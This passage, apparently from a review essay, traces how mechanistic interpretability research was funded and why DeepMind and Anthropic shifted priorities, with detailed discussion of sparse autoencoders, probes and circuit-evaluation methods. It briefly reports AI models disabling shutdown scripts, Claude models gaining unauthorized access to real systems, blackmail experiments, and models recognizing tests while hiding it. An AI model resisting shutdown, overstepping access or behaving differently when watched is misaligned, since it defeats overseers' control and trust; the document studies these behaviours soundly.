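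The effect on newcomers was probably larger. MATS asked its winter fellows what they would have done without the program. About 37% said they would have done alignment research anyway, with or without a mentor. Another 21% said they would have worked at a technology company on something other than alignment, and 13% said they would have taken classes. These are guesses by people who had just been accepted, but they suggest that the program brought in a substantial number who would otherwise have spent that winter on something else. Fellows worked on their mentors' subjects, and the share working on interpretability fell when MATS decided to reduce it.

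More than money held the community together. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, gave large sums to AI safety and related causes. The fund collapsed with his company that November, but Ahmed and colleagues found that the community was still strong afterward. Open Philanthropy still funded some of the work, however, so the community's survival after losing one rich donor is little evidence of what would happen if it lost them all.

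The best test would compare applicants who narrowly won a place or grant with those who narrowly missed one, and see what each group was studying a few years later. MATS could run that comparison because in 2026 it had ranked lists of applicants, some of whom were on a waiting list.

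## Company laboratories and the change of priorities

Donors can fund research on AI models, but a few companies own the most capable models and employ many of the best-known interpretability researchers. In 2025 and 2026, the teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic turned away from their original aim of understanding whole networks. Both published their reasons, so we can compare those reasons with the dates, the experimental results and the choices of researchers elsewhere.

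### What a company controls

A researcher needs a model's weights to record or change its activations. Anyone can download the weights of open models such as Google's Gemma, but companies rarely release those of their most capable models. Outsiders can do little with those models except send them text and read the replies.

Researchers at one company also can't look inside a rival's models. DeepMind's team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of mathematics problems and told it that it would be shut down before finishing them. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. The team read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and shut down. When they told it that shutdown came first, it always complied. But another group, Palisade,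 found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted after the same instruction. DeepMind's researchers guessed that models specialized in coding treat the script as a puzzle to solve, but they couldn't examine the internals of OpenAI's models to check.

A company also has the records of its models' training. DeepMind's team searched transcripts from the training of Gemini 3 Pro for odd behavior and found that the model had written "My trust in reality is fading". Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic is among the first to see the internals of each new Claude model. DeepMind's researchers thought this early access gave his team a good chance of finding something interesting just by exploring, but they advised most people to check after about two weeks whether a project was making progress.

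Companies have the computing power to train large autoencoders, and they sometimes share them. DeepMind released a collection of autoencoders for Gemma. The Stanford-led *AxBench* study then used them to show how poorly autoencoders steered a model. Outsiders would have found it much harder to criticize the method without DeepMind's release.

When outsiders examine a closed model, the company sets the terms. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. But they had worked only from the company's report, and they expected different terms in future. They were reviewing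 risk rather than interpretability, but anyone auditing a closed model's internals would also need the company's permission.

### From Distill to the Transformer Circuits Thread

Olah's first Circuits series appeared in Distill, a volunteer-edited journal he had co-founded. Distill stopped publishing in July 2021, when its editors said they were burned out. That December, Olah's group started the Transformer Circuits Thread on its own website. The new articles kept the length, interactive diagrams and much of the name of the old series, but the group now both wrote the articles and decided what to publish.

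The Thread also carries short reports on unfinished work. In one of these, published in *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described an improved tool for reading the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. Ayonrinde, who had earlier proposed a strict definition of mechanistic interpretability, did this work as an Anthropic fellow. The team asks readers to treat the results on the page like those of "a colleague sharing some thoughts or preliminary experiments". This warning is fair and lets the team share ideas months before a finished paper. But Anthropic's unfinished work gets far more attention from outsiders than most other groups' unfinished work does.

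The spread of sparse autoencoders shows how much influence the Thread had. In October 2023 Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, which used one to find features in a small language model. By April 2024, the main goals of Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team were to scale autoencoders to larger models and to study the basic science of how they work. The team later dated its progress from Anthropic's paper, and said it had learned little in the six months that followed.

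The idea of using autoencoders came from several places, but Anthropic was able to make it the field's main topic, while people who knew a simpler method struggled to get attention for it. In an online discussion that included Marks, a researcher recalled that someone in the MATS training program had been working on autoencoders in 2023. The researcher's own group at MATS had found that subtracting the average activations on one set of texts from those on another worked very well for both classifying and steering. The group published the comparison only as one figure in a much longer paper, and its members later thought they should have featured it more prominently. *AxBench* reached a similar conclusion about this method in 2025, after many groups had spent a year or more on autoencoders.

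Company researchers also help write the field's lists of unsolved problems. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has coauthors from Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as from nonprofits and universities.

### Why companies pay for interpretability

The best-supported reason is that companies want to know whether their models are safe. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it, the rate of misaligned behavior had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognizing tests. Lindsey's team took the difference in activations between a prompt about being in a test and one about talking to a real user, then subtracted that difference while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8%. A company that cared only about its reputation would have preferred to stop at 0%. The subtracted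 difference might have contained something that itself caused bad behavior, though DeepMind's researchers, who examined the case, doubted this.

Anthropic has since used a more elaborate tool for such audits. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool, which uses two copies of a model. One is trained to describe an activation in words, and the other to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding the activation closely. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used the tool to find cases where the model internally represented its situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. Training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers checked these findings with other methods.

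The same work can improve a product. Finding out why Gemini ignores an instruction fixes a bug as well as investigating a danger. DeepMind's team found that autoencoders helped them notice flaws in a dataset, and that probes needing little compute could monitor a model for misuse. They also preferred simple methods, partly because engineers won't run complicated ones on a working product. People outside the companies can't tell how much of the interpretability budget is for safety and how much is for products, because both motives usually lead to the same project.

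Recruitment is harder to document as a motive. DeepMind's team ended its statement by inviting others to join its approach, and Anthropic's fellowship lets the company work with people before deciding whether to hire them. Students have asked for mechanistic interpretability by name, which also gives a company a reason to have a well-known team. But none of this shows that a company chose a research topic to attract staff.

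A good reputation can help a company win customers and political influence. Anthropic describes its interpretability research under the heading "Safety through understanding" and says it helps the company trust the models it builds. Lindsey's team also explains the causes of misbehavior to the public after an incident. More direct evidence of a political purpose comes from Anthropic's alignment-science team. A member of that team told a journalist that the point of an experiment in which models resorted to blackmail was "to have something to describe to policymakers" (Willison, 2026). That experiment tested behavior, so it doesn't show why Anthropic funds the study of activations.

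Companies can also use interpretability to argue against regulation. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, told the UK House of Lords that recent advances had solved the black-box problem. Sharkey and colleagues cite this as an example of how people can misuse the field's results. The claim was false, because no one could explain a large model completely, and the leading result of that autumn concerned a language model with a single layer. Olah's group hadn't made the claim, but investors could exaggerate announcements of progress.

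Goodfire, a start-up whose business is interpretability, sells products for language models and the life sciences. In April 2025 it announced a $50 million funding round that included Anthropic. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI later held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or a partnership. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who had worked at OpenAI.

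### DeepMind's test of autoencoders

In the first half of 2024, DeepMind's team tried to make autoencoders copy activations more accurately while using few features at a time. Nanda, who leads the team, later said he hadn't learned much from this. The scores improved, but nobody knew what people could do with a better score. So the team compared autoencoders with simpler methods on a task that mattered outside interpretability.

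The task was to detect harmful intent in a user's message, including messages disguised by a jailbreak, which is wording meant to get around a model's safety training. The team expected autoencoders to have an advantage. An ordinary linear probe reads all of a layer's activations, so it may learn accidental patterns in the training examples. A probe that reads only a few autoencoder features has fewer chances to do this, and should handle unfamiliar messages better if those features represent the right concepts.

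Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the outcome in March 2025 as *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. They used a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and made the final test differ from the training examples in several ways:

| | Training | Final test |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of messages | One harmful and one harmless dataset | Different datasets, including harmless messages that look harmful |
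| Jailbreaks | Four, including role-play and a string of odd characters | Two others |
| Harmless tasks using harmful text | Count its words, or ignore it | Repeat it in capitals, or list synonyms |
| Number of examples | 4,046, plus 1,014 for validation | 3,850 |

The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the final test. A probe that read a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training examples. A probe that read about 20 features could fit them and handle new examples of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the final test, where the team had expected it to do better. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

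The team also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations instead of the originals. This probe did significantly worse on the final test, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded information about harmful intent and that limiting each probe to a few features was only part of the problem.

The comparison was slightly unfair to autoencoders, because the team had used them to discover that the harmful and harmless training messages differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. The team then removed these differences, which might otherwise have caused errors in the linear probe. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods could uncover such flaws too. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they called their new results on autoencoders "substantially more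 negative" than those they had posted a few months earlier.

Sam Marks, whose post at Northeastern had been funded by Open Philanthropy, disputed what the experiment showed. He thought even a perfect autoencoder might not produce a probe that worked better on unfamiliar messages. In his view, the team had tested whether classifiers work better when they rely on a few sensible concepts, and the result was evidence against interpretability in general as much as against autoencoders. He considered a linear probe ordinary machine learning if researchers only use it to classify and don't study the direction it finds.

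Another reader pointed out that the team had started from a human concept. If the model had its own concept that nearly matched harmful intent, an autoencoder might have found that one and so done worse than a probe trained on human labels. The reader suggested testing which method better predicts the model's own behavior, such as whether it will refuse a request. That would have been a better test of discovery, but the team had wanted to know whether autoencoders would help with a task people cared about, and they didn't help with this one.

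Nanda replied to Marks that more than one experiment had changed his mind. Autoencoders had also given disappointing results in attempts to make models forget information. They missed some features and distorted others, and their few successes seemed contrived. If they were as good as people had hoped, he wrote, "it really should not be this hard to find good use cases". The team stopped prioritizing improvements to autoencoders but kept using them to discover things nobody had thought to look for.

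### DeepMind's pragmatic interpretability

In December 2025 the team extended this reasoning from autoencoders to its whole program. In an approach it called pragmatic interpretability, researchers choose a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, then find a task on today's models that measures progress toward it. For example, an auditing game like Anthropic's can measure progress toward catching a scheming model. Researchers try the simplest methods first, including ones that don't use the model's internals, and develop new methods only if those fail.

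The team gave three main reasons for the change in priorities. First, it was disappointed with the results of ambitious reverse-engineering, including its own. Second, newer models showed behavior worth investigating that researchers could previously only imagine, such as recognizing when they were being tested. Third, most existing techniques struggled with models that reason at length and act over many steps. Autoencoders also still made large errors when reconstructing their inputs, and larger ones found concepts that smaller ones had missed.

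In the statement, Nanda and his colleagues also abandoned part of the boundary that mechanistic researchers had drawn in 2020. They wrote that they had once thought methods that use a model's internals were inherently more rigorous, but no longer did. They admitted that much of what they now proposed wasn't mechanistic interpretability in the classic sense, and they considered the name unimportant. Their team used to work on "mechanistic AND interpretability", which meant using a model's internals to understand it. It would now accept "mechanistic OR interpretability", which also covers steering a model without understanding it and understanding a model from its written reasoning.

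They acknowledged that their approach had a weakness too, since a lie detector could score perfectly on a test by recognizing only models that write "I should lie now" and still miss a model that lies more carefully. They recommended asking regularly how a task might differ from the real goal. Lindsey was warier of such tasks. His team preferred to explore an interesting question freely and use an objective task only at the end, to check its findings. Its work on how models recognize tests had begun when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model toward believing it was in real use.

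### Anthropic's announcement

A year later, on December 3, 2026, Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic. The team had mainly pursued a long-term plan to break networks into understandable parts and describe how the parts work together. It now gives more weight to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It still does basic science, including research on how models think and how training shapes their later behavior, but no longer expects to begin with a complete list of parts.

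Lindsey's reasons concerned current models more than the failures of old methods. Anthropic needed to know why Claude had attacked real systems during tests, and the answer often depended on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Models were also becoming harder to monitor by reading their written reasoning. Lindsey cited OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than an earlier model's, and Anthropic's own experience with Claude.

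Research results also contributed to the change of priorities. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while tools that translate activations into text were improving. Anthropic had begun to build monitors based on these tools, though the team didn't think they were reliable enough to be the main defense.

Unlike DeepMind, Anthropic didn't reject autoencoders. In June, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) still described them in *Circuits Updates* as "a valuable tool" and proposed a new version. Kantamneni, who had helped show the weaknesses of sparse autoencoders a year earlier, helped lead the natural language autoencoder paper. His move to Anthropic suggests that the company was willing to hire a critic of a method it had made famous.

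### The defense of ambitious interpretability

DeepMind's statement drew replies from researchers who still wanted full understanding. Within days Leo Gao of OpenAI published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, and David Bau wrote *In Defense of Curiosity*. Richard Ngo, who had already defended interpretability as basic science, thought planning for impact steers people away from important discoveries. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict a theory's uses before inventing it, and considering only plans that would work within ten years. Rohin Shah, who works at DeepMind, replied that most progress comes from smaller steps.

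Nanda's team conceded that undirected research might produce the largest breakthroughs, and its members disagreed about how much of it the field needed. They argued only that the next researcher should probably choose practical work, because curiosity already attracted many people to undirected research. They couldn't easily say how many people were still attempting full reverse-engineering, so it is hard to judge whether too many were.

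Ngo's argument supports doing some ambitious research but doesn't show that it can succeed. Cammarata tried to show this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he presented as a working hypothesis. He thinks the field failed to understand networks because it replaced their neurons with autoencoder features. If he is right, disappointing results with autoencoders are weak evidence about whether people can understand the networks themselves.

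The toy network mixes unrelated words because it has too few neurons. Cammarata thinks real networks with too few neurons usually have each neuron cover a broader category instead. A small image network might have one neuron for cars in general, while a larger one has neurons for particular kinds of car. He trained versions of an improved InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly understandable at every size.

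Cammarata also revisited the example that had introduced many researchers to superposition. In 2019 he and Olah found a car detector in InceptionV1 whose output seemed to spread over several dog-detecting neurons. They took this to mean the network was storing "car" in a combination of dog neurons for later layers to use. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit of the same kind.

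Language models still have neurons that respond to apparently unrelated things. Cammarata attributes this to how neurons develop during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and later responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think the combination arbitrary.

Cammarata's estimates of how many neurons are interpretable are far more optimistic than earlier results. In 2023 Anthropic rated the interpretability of neurons in a small language model on a scale of 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He now estimates, from preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, that about 90% have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs, counting a neuron's positive and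 negative activations separately. Better tools and newer models may explain much of the difference, but he acknowledges that the figures depend on how many weak activations he includes and on what counts as one job. For example, one neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give him some support from outside Goodfire. They looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model was active for two seemingly unrelated topics, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and it added the word "John" in both cases. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

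Researchers have found that they usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. These neurons tend to represent related concepts, so people can still interpret them, but no single neuron holds the fact. To explain the model's answer, researchers must label each one and then work out how all the neurons combine.

DeepMind's researchers had been less hopeful about networks than Cammarata. They suspected that a network has some clear structure, which accounts for the main features of its behavior, and a long tail of increasingly messy rules that also affect its performance. Cammarata's percentages are consistent with both views, because the messy rules could lie in the weak activations, in the neurons he hasn't explained or in the connections between neurons. Goodfire also benefits commercially if people believe that networks are understandable, which is a reason to want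 checks from other groups, such as Shone and Dunlap's at Anthropic.

Marks doubted that complete and precise explanations would be worth much more than rough ones, and thought that if interpretability was ever going to be useful, rough versions should be useful already. He expected the main benefit to come where people can't collect data that isolate the behavior they want to stop. In one experiment, a classifier had learned to guess people's professions partly from their gender. He and his colleagues found the features related to gender and removed them, without needing examples labeled by gender. Deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too, which made him less confident that the method would succeed on harder problems, though he still thought the general argument was sound.

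### Results, incentives or urgency

Experimental results best explain DeepMind's change of priorities. The team gave its favored method a test it could have passed, saw the method fail, and compared the failure with similar ones elsewhere before changing its plans. People outside Google, who didn't share its interests, were reaching similar conclusions. One researcher had announced a move away from mechanistic interpretability almost a year before DeepMind's statement, and Open Philanthropy had already asked for comparisons with simpler methods in its 2025 call.

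But researchers disagreed about how to respond to the results. Nanda took them as a reason to work on practical tasks, Marks took them as a reason to choose better applications, and Cammarata came to believe that the field should go back to studying neurons. Anthropic continued to develop autoencoders for more than a year after DeepMind had lost enthusiasm for them.

Nanda's team denied that it needed to prove itself useful to Google, and said it had considerable freedom. Employees would probably say this even if it were false, so their denial is weak evidence. Stronger evidence is that they published results that reduced the value of their own work and of the autoencoders they had released. They also pointed out that safety researchers outside the large companies, such as Buck Shlegeris and Stephen Casper, had already argued for a similar approach.

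A company could still have influenced its researchers' choices through what it gave them to study, without a manager telling them what to work on. People who can read Gemini's training transcripts will find puzzles that nobody outside Google can see, and solving them will often help Google. Lindsey's team had the same kind of opportunity with each new version of Claude. This access may have made practical work more attractive, even if the researchers chose it for the sake of safety.

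But working for a company doesn't always lead people to practical research. Gao at OpenAI and Cammarata at Goodfire defended ambitious interpretability, as did Bau at a university. Goodfire sells interpretability, so it may have a commercial reason to support ambitious research, while a large developer has more reason to want quick help with its models.

Dan Hendrycks blamed the field's earlier commitment to reverse-engineering on its culture. He thanked Nanda for changing course openly, when "most people pivot quietly", but called the failure foreseeable and accused the community of worshiping geniuses, naming Olah. Many readers disagreed. Olah's standing probably helped make autoencoders popular, but DeepMind's researchers also had a scientific reason to try them: a method that could break any activation into clear concepts would have made much of their other work easier.

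Urgency explains the change less well than it first seems to. DeepMind's team wanted its work to be useful within about ten years, and particularly valued work that would help if advanced AI arrived in two to five. But it said it would want frequent tests of progress even if such AI were 20 years away. In 2025 Amodei had used the shortage of time to argue for a more ambitious program, so urgency has served as an argument for both plans. A team that expects little time will give up the goal of full understanding only if it also doubts that it can reach that goal soon enough.

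At Anthropic, urgency had more to do with present events. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives the dates of the incidents that led the company to need investigators. On July 30 Anthropic reported three cases of Claude models gaining unauthorized access to real systems, and on August 4 the UK AI Security Institute reported another. The change in priorities began before the summer's incidents, though they may have hastened it. Anthropic had published its natural language autoencoders on May 7, after using them to audit a Claude model, and Lindsey wrote that the priorities had shifted over the past year.

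## What counts as evidence for an interpretation

Nanda, Marks and Cammarata drew different lessons from the same disappointing results with autoencoders, partly because interpretability researchers have never agreed on what counts as good evidence. Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim tried to organize the question in *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). They described three levels of evaluation:

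- Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation on people doing a real task, such as doctors making diagnoses with a model's help.
- Human-grounded evaluation also uses people but gives them a simpler task, such as predicting a model's output from an explanation of it.
- Functionally grounded evaluation uses no people. Researchers measure some property that they take as a stand-in for quality, such as how short a set of rules is.

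Each test on the list is easier to run than the one before it but gives weaker evidence of whether an explanation helps anyone. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought proxy measures were most appropriate once experiments with people had supported them.

Researchers in human-computer interaction have favored user studies, though few papers on explainable AI include one. A user study can show that an explanation helps people, as studies in DARPA's program sometimes did, but a false explanation can also persuade people. Kim and her colleagues avoided this problem when they tested saliency maps. They had already measured how much each network relied on captions, so they could mark people's answers right or wrong.

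Deep-learning researchers have preferred benchmarks, which rank methods by their scores on the same task. *AxBench* showed that prompting steered a model better than autoencoders did, but someone first had to decide that steering was worth measuring.

### Networks as objects of natural science

In "Zoom In", Olah and colleagues considered both standards and proposed another. They drew on the historian Thomas Kuhn, who distinguished "normal science", in which researchers share a paradigm, from periods when they don't. They thought interpretability was in such a period, since researchers disagreed about what to study, which methods to use and how to judge the results. They suggested studying a network as a biologist studies an organism, by making falsifiable claims about it.

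They thought this was rare because it is hard to say anything reliably true about a whole network. A circuit of a few neurons is small enough for definite claims, and for the smallest circuits those claims become questions of mathematics. But each claim covers very little of what the model does.

Olah's group took much of this standard from neuroscience. In 2019 the neuroscientist Brian Wandell criticized them for not using tuning curves. They thanked him for the criticism and made tuning curves part of their case for curve detectors. They thought their seven arguments together met neuroscientists' standards, but admitted that the neurons might still respond to something else on rare occasions. Researchers who require claims to be refutable must still decide which rival explanations to test and when to stop testing.

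Anthropic published a fuller defense of this approach in 2024, Olah and Jermyn's *Reflections on Qualitative Research*. It argues that early sciences are often qualitative, and that people have to discover cells before they can count them. Researchers trained in mature fields may turn to numbers too soon. Statisticians illustrate the danger with Anscombe's quartet, four sets of data that have the same mean, spread and correlation but look very different when plotted.

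Olah and Jermyn were especially critical of papers that invent a measure, declare that it captures some property, and then measure it carefully. That care is wasted if the measure doesn't track the property. They gave an example from their own team, which had tried a new sparsity penalty for autoencoders. The summary statistics looked promising, and the researchers realized they were misleading only after looking at the features themselves.

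Some researchers have argued that a single number is most useful for choosing between a few known hypotheses. A nineteenth-century physicist comparing the known explanations of the Sun's energy would have missed the right one, because nobody knew about nuclear reactions yet.

Olah and Jermyn recommended testing whether a qualitative finding is real by looking for a pattern that is too detailed to be chance and can't have come from the instrument or anything else besides the object being studied. Robert Hooke's drawings of cells pass this test, even if he looked at hundreds of dull specimens first. Olah and Jermyn thought the weights between curve detectors pass too. Some saliency maps don't, because their detail may come from the photograph instead of the network.

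The rule about other sources is the hard part, because nobody can tell just by looking at a striking pattern whether the network, the data or the method produced it. A researcher who follows the rule will often need a controlled experiment.

### Testing a circuit by intervening

By 2020, NLP researchers such as Vig and Geiger had brought causal intervention to language models as a standard of evidence. A circuit is necessary for a behavior if the behavior gets worse without it. It is sufficient if it still produces the behavior when the researcher replaces the activations everywhere else. Barez and colleagues report that researchers often call a circuit faithful if it is both.

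Suppose a researcher has found a circuit that completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary". They measure the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its score for "John":

1. The full model gives a difference of 3.6.
2. With every component ablated, the difference is 0.2.
3. With only the circuit working normally, it is 3.1.

The faithfulness score is the share of the lost performance that the circuit restores:

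(3.1 − 0.2) / (3.6 − 0.2) = 2.9 / 3.4 ≈ 0.85

This result looks good but depends on several choices. It is higher than usual by one measure, since Barez and colleagues say that a circuit typically explains 60% to 80% of the variation in a behavior. The raw scores are logarithms, so a difference of 3.6 means that the full model gives "Mary" about 37 times the probability of "John". The ratio is 22 for the circuit alone and 1.2 for the ablated model. If the researcher had used these ratios instead, the same circuit would have scored 0.59. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that switching between raw scores and probabilities can also change which components look most important.

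A circuit's score also depends on which values replace the ablated activations. In the toy network that files messages, suppose someone proposes that Neuron 2 is the whole circuit for filing "rain" under Weather. Setting ablated neurons to zero leaves Weather at 0 when only Neuron 2 is working, so the circuit scores 0. Setting them to their averages over the three one-word messages makes Weather 0.33 with both neurons ablated and 0.83 with only Neuron 2 working, compared with 1 in the full network, so the circuit scores 0.75.

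An average can also hide failures. The 3.1 could be the mean over ten prompts, with the circuit matching the full model's 3.6 on nine of them and giving −1.4 on the tenth, where it prefers "John". That failure may not matter to someone who wants to understand the model's usual behavior, but it should matter to someone looking for rare, dangerous behavior.

A high score doesn't show that the circuit is unique or small, since the entire network scores 1. The score can also exceed 1. If other components normally suppress "Mary", the circuit alone may give a difference of 4.0 and score 1.12. Barez and colleagues point out that the score also becomes erratic when the full and ablated models perform almost equally, because the denominator is then close to zero.

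Finally, the score doesn't show what the components are computing. In 2022, Lawrence Chan, Ryan Greenblatt and other safety researchers published a LessWrong post on causal scrubbing, a method meant to test explanations of what components compute. The researcher swaps activations between inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. If the explanation is right, the model should behave as before.

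Even a test designed to catch false explanations depends on what the researcher measures. For example, someone who thinks Neuron 1 only records whether a word is an outdoor word should be able to swap its activations between "goal" and "rain" without changing the result. After the swap, "goal" still goes to Sport and "rain" still goes to Weather, so the wrong explanation passes. It fails if the researcher checks the folder scores, because Sport drops from 1 to 0.6 for "goal" and Weather rises from 1 to 2 for "rain".

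### Features from networks that learned nothing

Heap and colleagues found that features from random language models often scored about as well as features from trained ones. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. In their main test, they gave a language model a feature's description and texts with some words marked, and the model used the description to judge whether the marks were in the right places.

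A further control replaced the numbers that represent each word with fresh random noise every time the word appeared. The scores then fell to about the level of guessing. The test was therefore detecting something real in the random models, most likely that the same word always enters a model in the same form. One feature in an untrained model responded to "trainers" whether the text was about tennis coaches, training equipment or running shoes. A description of that feature can be accurate without revealing anything the model has learned.

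Heap and colleagues considered two explanations for why random models might produce such tidy features. Text may already have the right structure, since any particular word is rare, and random weights may preserve that structure. Or random networks may add structure of their own. Experiments on artificial data gave some support to both explanations.

They concluded only that an average score can hide the difference between trained and random models, as Olah and Jermyn had warned, not that autoencoders find nothing in trained models. The result also depends on the model and data. Anthropic had found in 2023 that such scores did distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one, and another group found that autoencoders recovered much more structure from trained chess models than from random ones.

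In experiments on artificial data, Korznikov and colleagues packed 3,200 features into activations of 100 numbers. When all the features were equally common, one popular autoencoder design accounted for about 67% of the variation in the data but found 3 of the features. Another design, TopK, found 99.9% of them. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK found 43%, and every design found mainly the common ones. A feature for deception might well be rare, so an auditor couldn't assume that an autoencoder had found it just because it reproduced the activations well.

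### Explanations as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, from December 2025, treats these failures as statistical problems. The researchers ran 300 film review sentences, each labeled positive or negative, through a BERT model with random weights. They averaged the activations over each sentence, found the main directions of variation in each layer, and tested whether each direction correlated with the labels. Some did by the usual standard, which a meaningless result passes 5% of the time, so about ten of every 200 meaningless comparisons should pass.

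Statisticians correct for many comparisons by requiring stronger evidence, and the paper acknowledges that the correlations would probably disappear under such a correction. A probe also predicted the labels better than chance, which is harder to dismiss. Like other probe results, though, this shows only that the information is present, not that the network learned to compute it.

The paper proposes treating an explanation as a simplified model of the network, which researchers estimate from a limited number of experiments. They should state which questions the explanation is meant to answer, which kinds of explanation they considered and how they measured its errors. They should also report their uncertainty, as a pollster would, and compare the result with what the same method finds in a suitable random network. This comparison needn't take much computation. A trained network would beat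 all of 20 randomized ones by luck only 1 time in 21, which is just below 5%.

More data can't always settle which explanation of a network is right. If a network has two routes to the same answer and either is enough, two researchers can each show that a different route is sufficient, and both explanations will score well. The paper calls such explanations non-identifiable, meaning that the evidence can't single one out. Researchers then need an experiment that can distinguish between them, or they should report all the explanations that fit. This applies even to researchers who believe that each network has one true algorithm, because they still need evidence to identify it.

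The paper exempts exploratory research, whose purpose is to produce hypotheses, so it is easier to reconcile with Olah and Jermyn's essay than it first appears. Looking closely at features is a good way to find new explanations, but a researcher who then claims that one of them describes how the network works should have to rule out alternatives.

### Two explanations of one network

The clearest example of competing explanations comes from networks small enough to study completely. These networks learn to combine two shuffles of five cards. There are 120 possible shuffles, which makes 14,400 pairs. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) still uses this setup, giving the network the answers to 40% of the pairs in training and leaving it to work out the rest. Such networks first memorize their training examples and start getting new pairs right only much later.

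Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) gave the earlier explanation in *A Toy Model of Universality*. They concluded that the network represents each shuffle as a matrix, a grid of numbers, and multiplies the two matrices to get the matrix for the combined shuffle. This generalized a previous finding that a network did clock arithmetic by turning numbers into rotations and combining them.

They had several kinds of evidence. Their explanation predicted patterns in the network's 120 output scores, and two of these patterns accounted for 84.8% of the variation. They reported finding the matrices in the network's weights and the product in its activations. Removing the parts their explanation identified as important ruined performance, while removing the rest did not hurt it and often improved it.

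Later that year, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and concluded instead that the network sorts shuffles into groups that share some property, such as where they send a particular card.

Suppose the question is whether two shuffles together move a card from place 1 to place 5. The first shuffle moves it from place 1 to some place in between, and the second moves a card from some place to place 5. The answer is yes if those two places are the same. A neuron can check this by adding two numbers:

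| Place in between | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number from one shuffle | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Number from the other | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

If both places are 2, the numbers cancel and the neuron stays at zero. If they are 2 and 4, the total is 4 and the neuron is active. If they are 4 and 2, the total is −4, which the neuron turns into zero, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed to detect that case. The answers for all 25 pairs of places are enough to identify the combined shuffle. Other neurons group shuffles differently, such as by whether they amount to an odd or even number of swaps.

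This explanation made unusual predictions, and Stander and colleagues tested them on 128 networks:

| Change to the network | Accuracy | Average error (loss) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 0.000002 |
| Exchange the parts that read the two shuffles | 1% | 4.8 |
| Reverse the signs for both shuffles | 100% | 0.000002 |
| Reverse the signs for one shuffle | 0% | 22.4 |
| Make negative totals positive instead of zero | 100% | Less than 0.000000000001 |

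The last result is the most striking. If a neuron's function is to detect any total other than zero, it should work better when it no longer ignores negative totals, and it did. The matrix explanation gave no reason to expect this improvement.

Stander and colleagues argued that most of the earlier evidence fit both explanations, that the network multiplied matrices and that it counted shared groups. They proved that a network counting shared groups would also produce the output patterns that Chughtai and colleagues had seen. Removing components couldn't distinguish between the explanations either, since both teams had identified important weights and disagreed about what those weights did. Stander and colleagues found no sign that the network multiplied matrices, except in the simple case of odd and even shuffles.

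Both papers passed peer review at ICML. The dispute was friendly, and Stander and colleagues thanked Chughtai for helpful discussions and Nanda for telling them not to hold back for fear of offending him.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), a third group, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, worked on reconciling the explanations. They found further structure in the networks and used it to construct compact proofs, which are mathematical guarantees of a network's accuracy that take less work than checking every input. A vague or mistaken explanation is of little help in writing such a proof. In Lan and colleagues' summary, both earlier papers were partly right.

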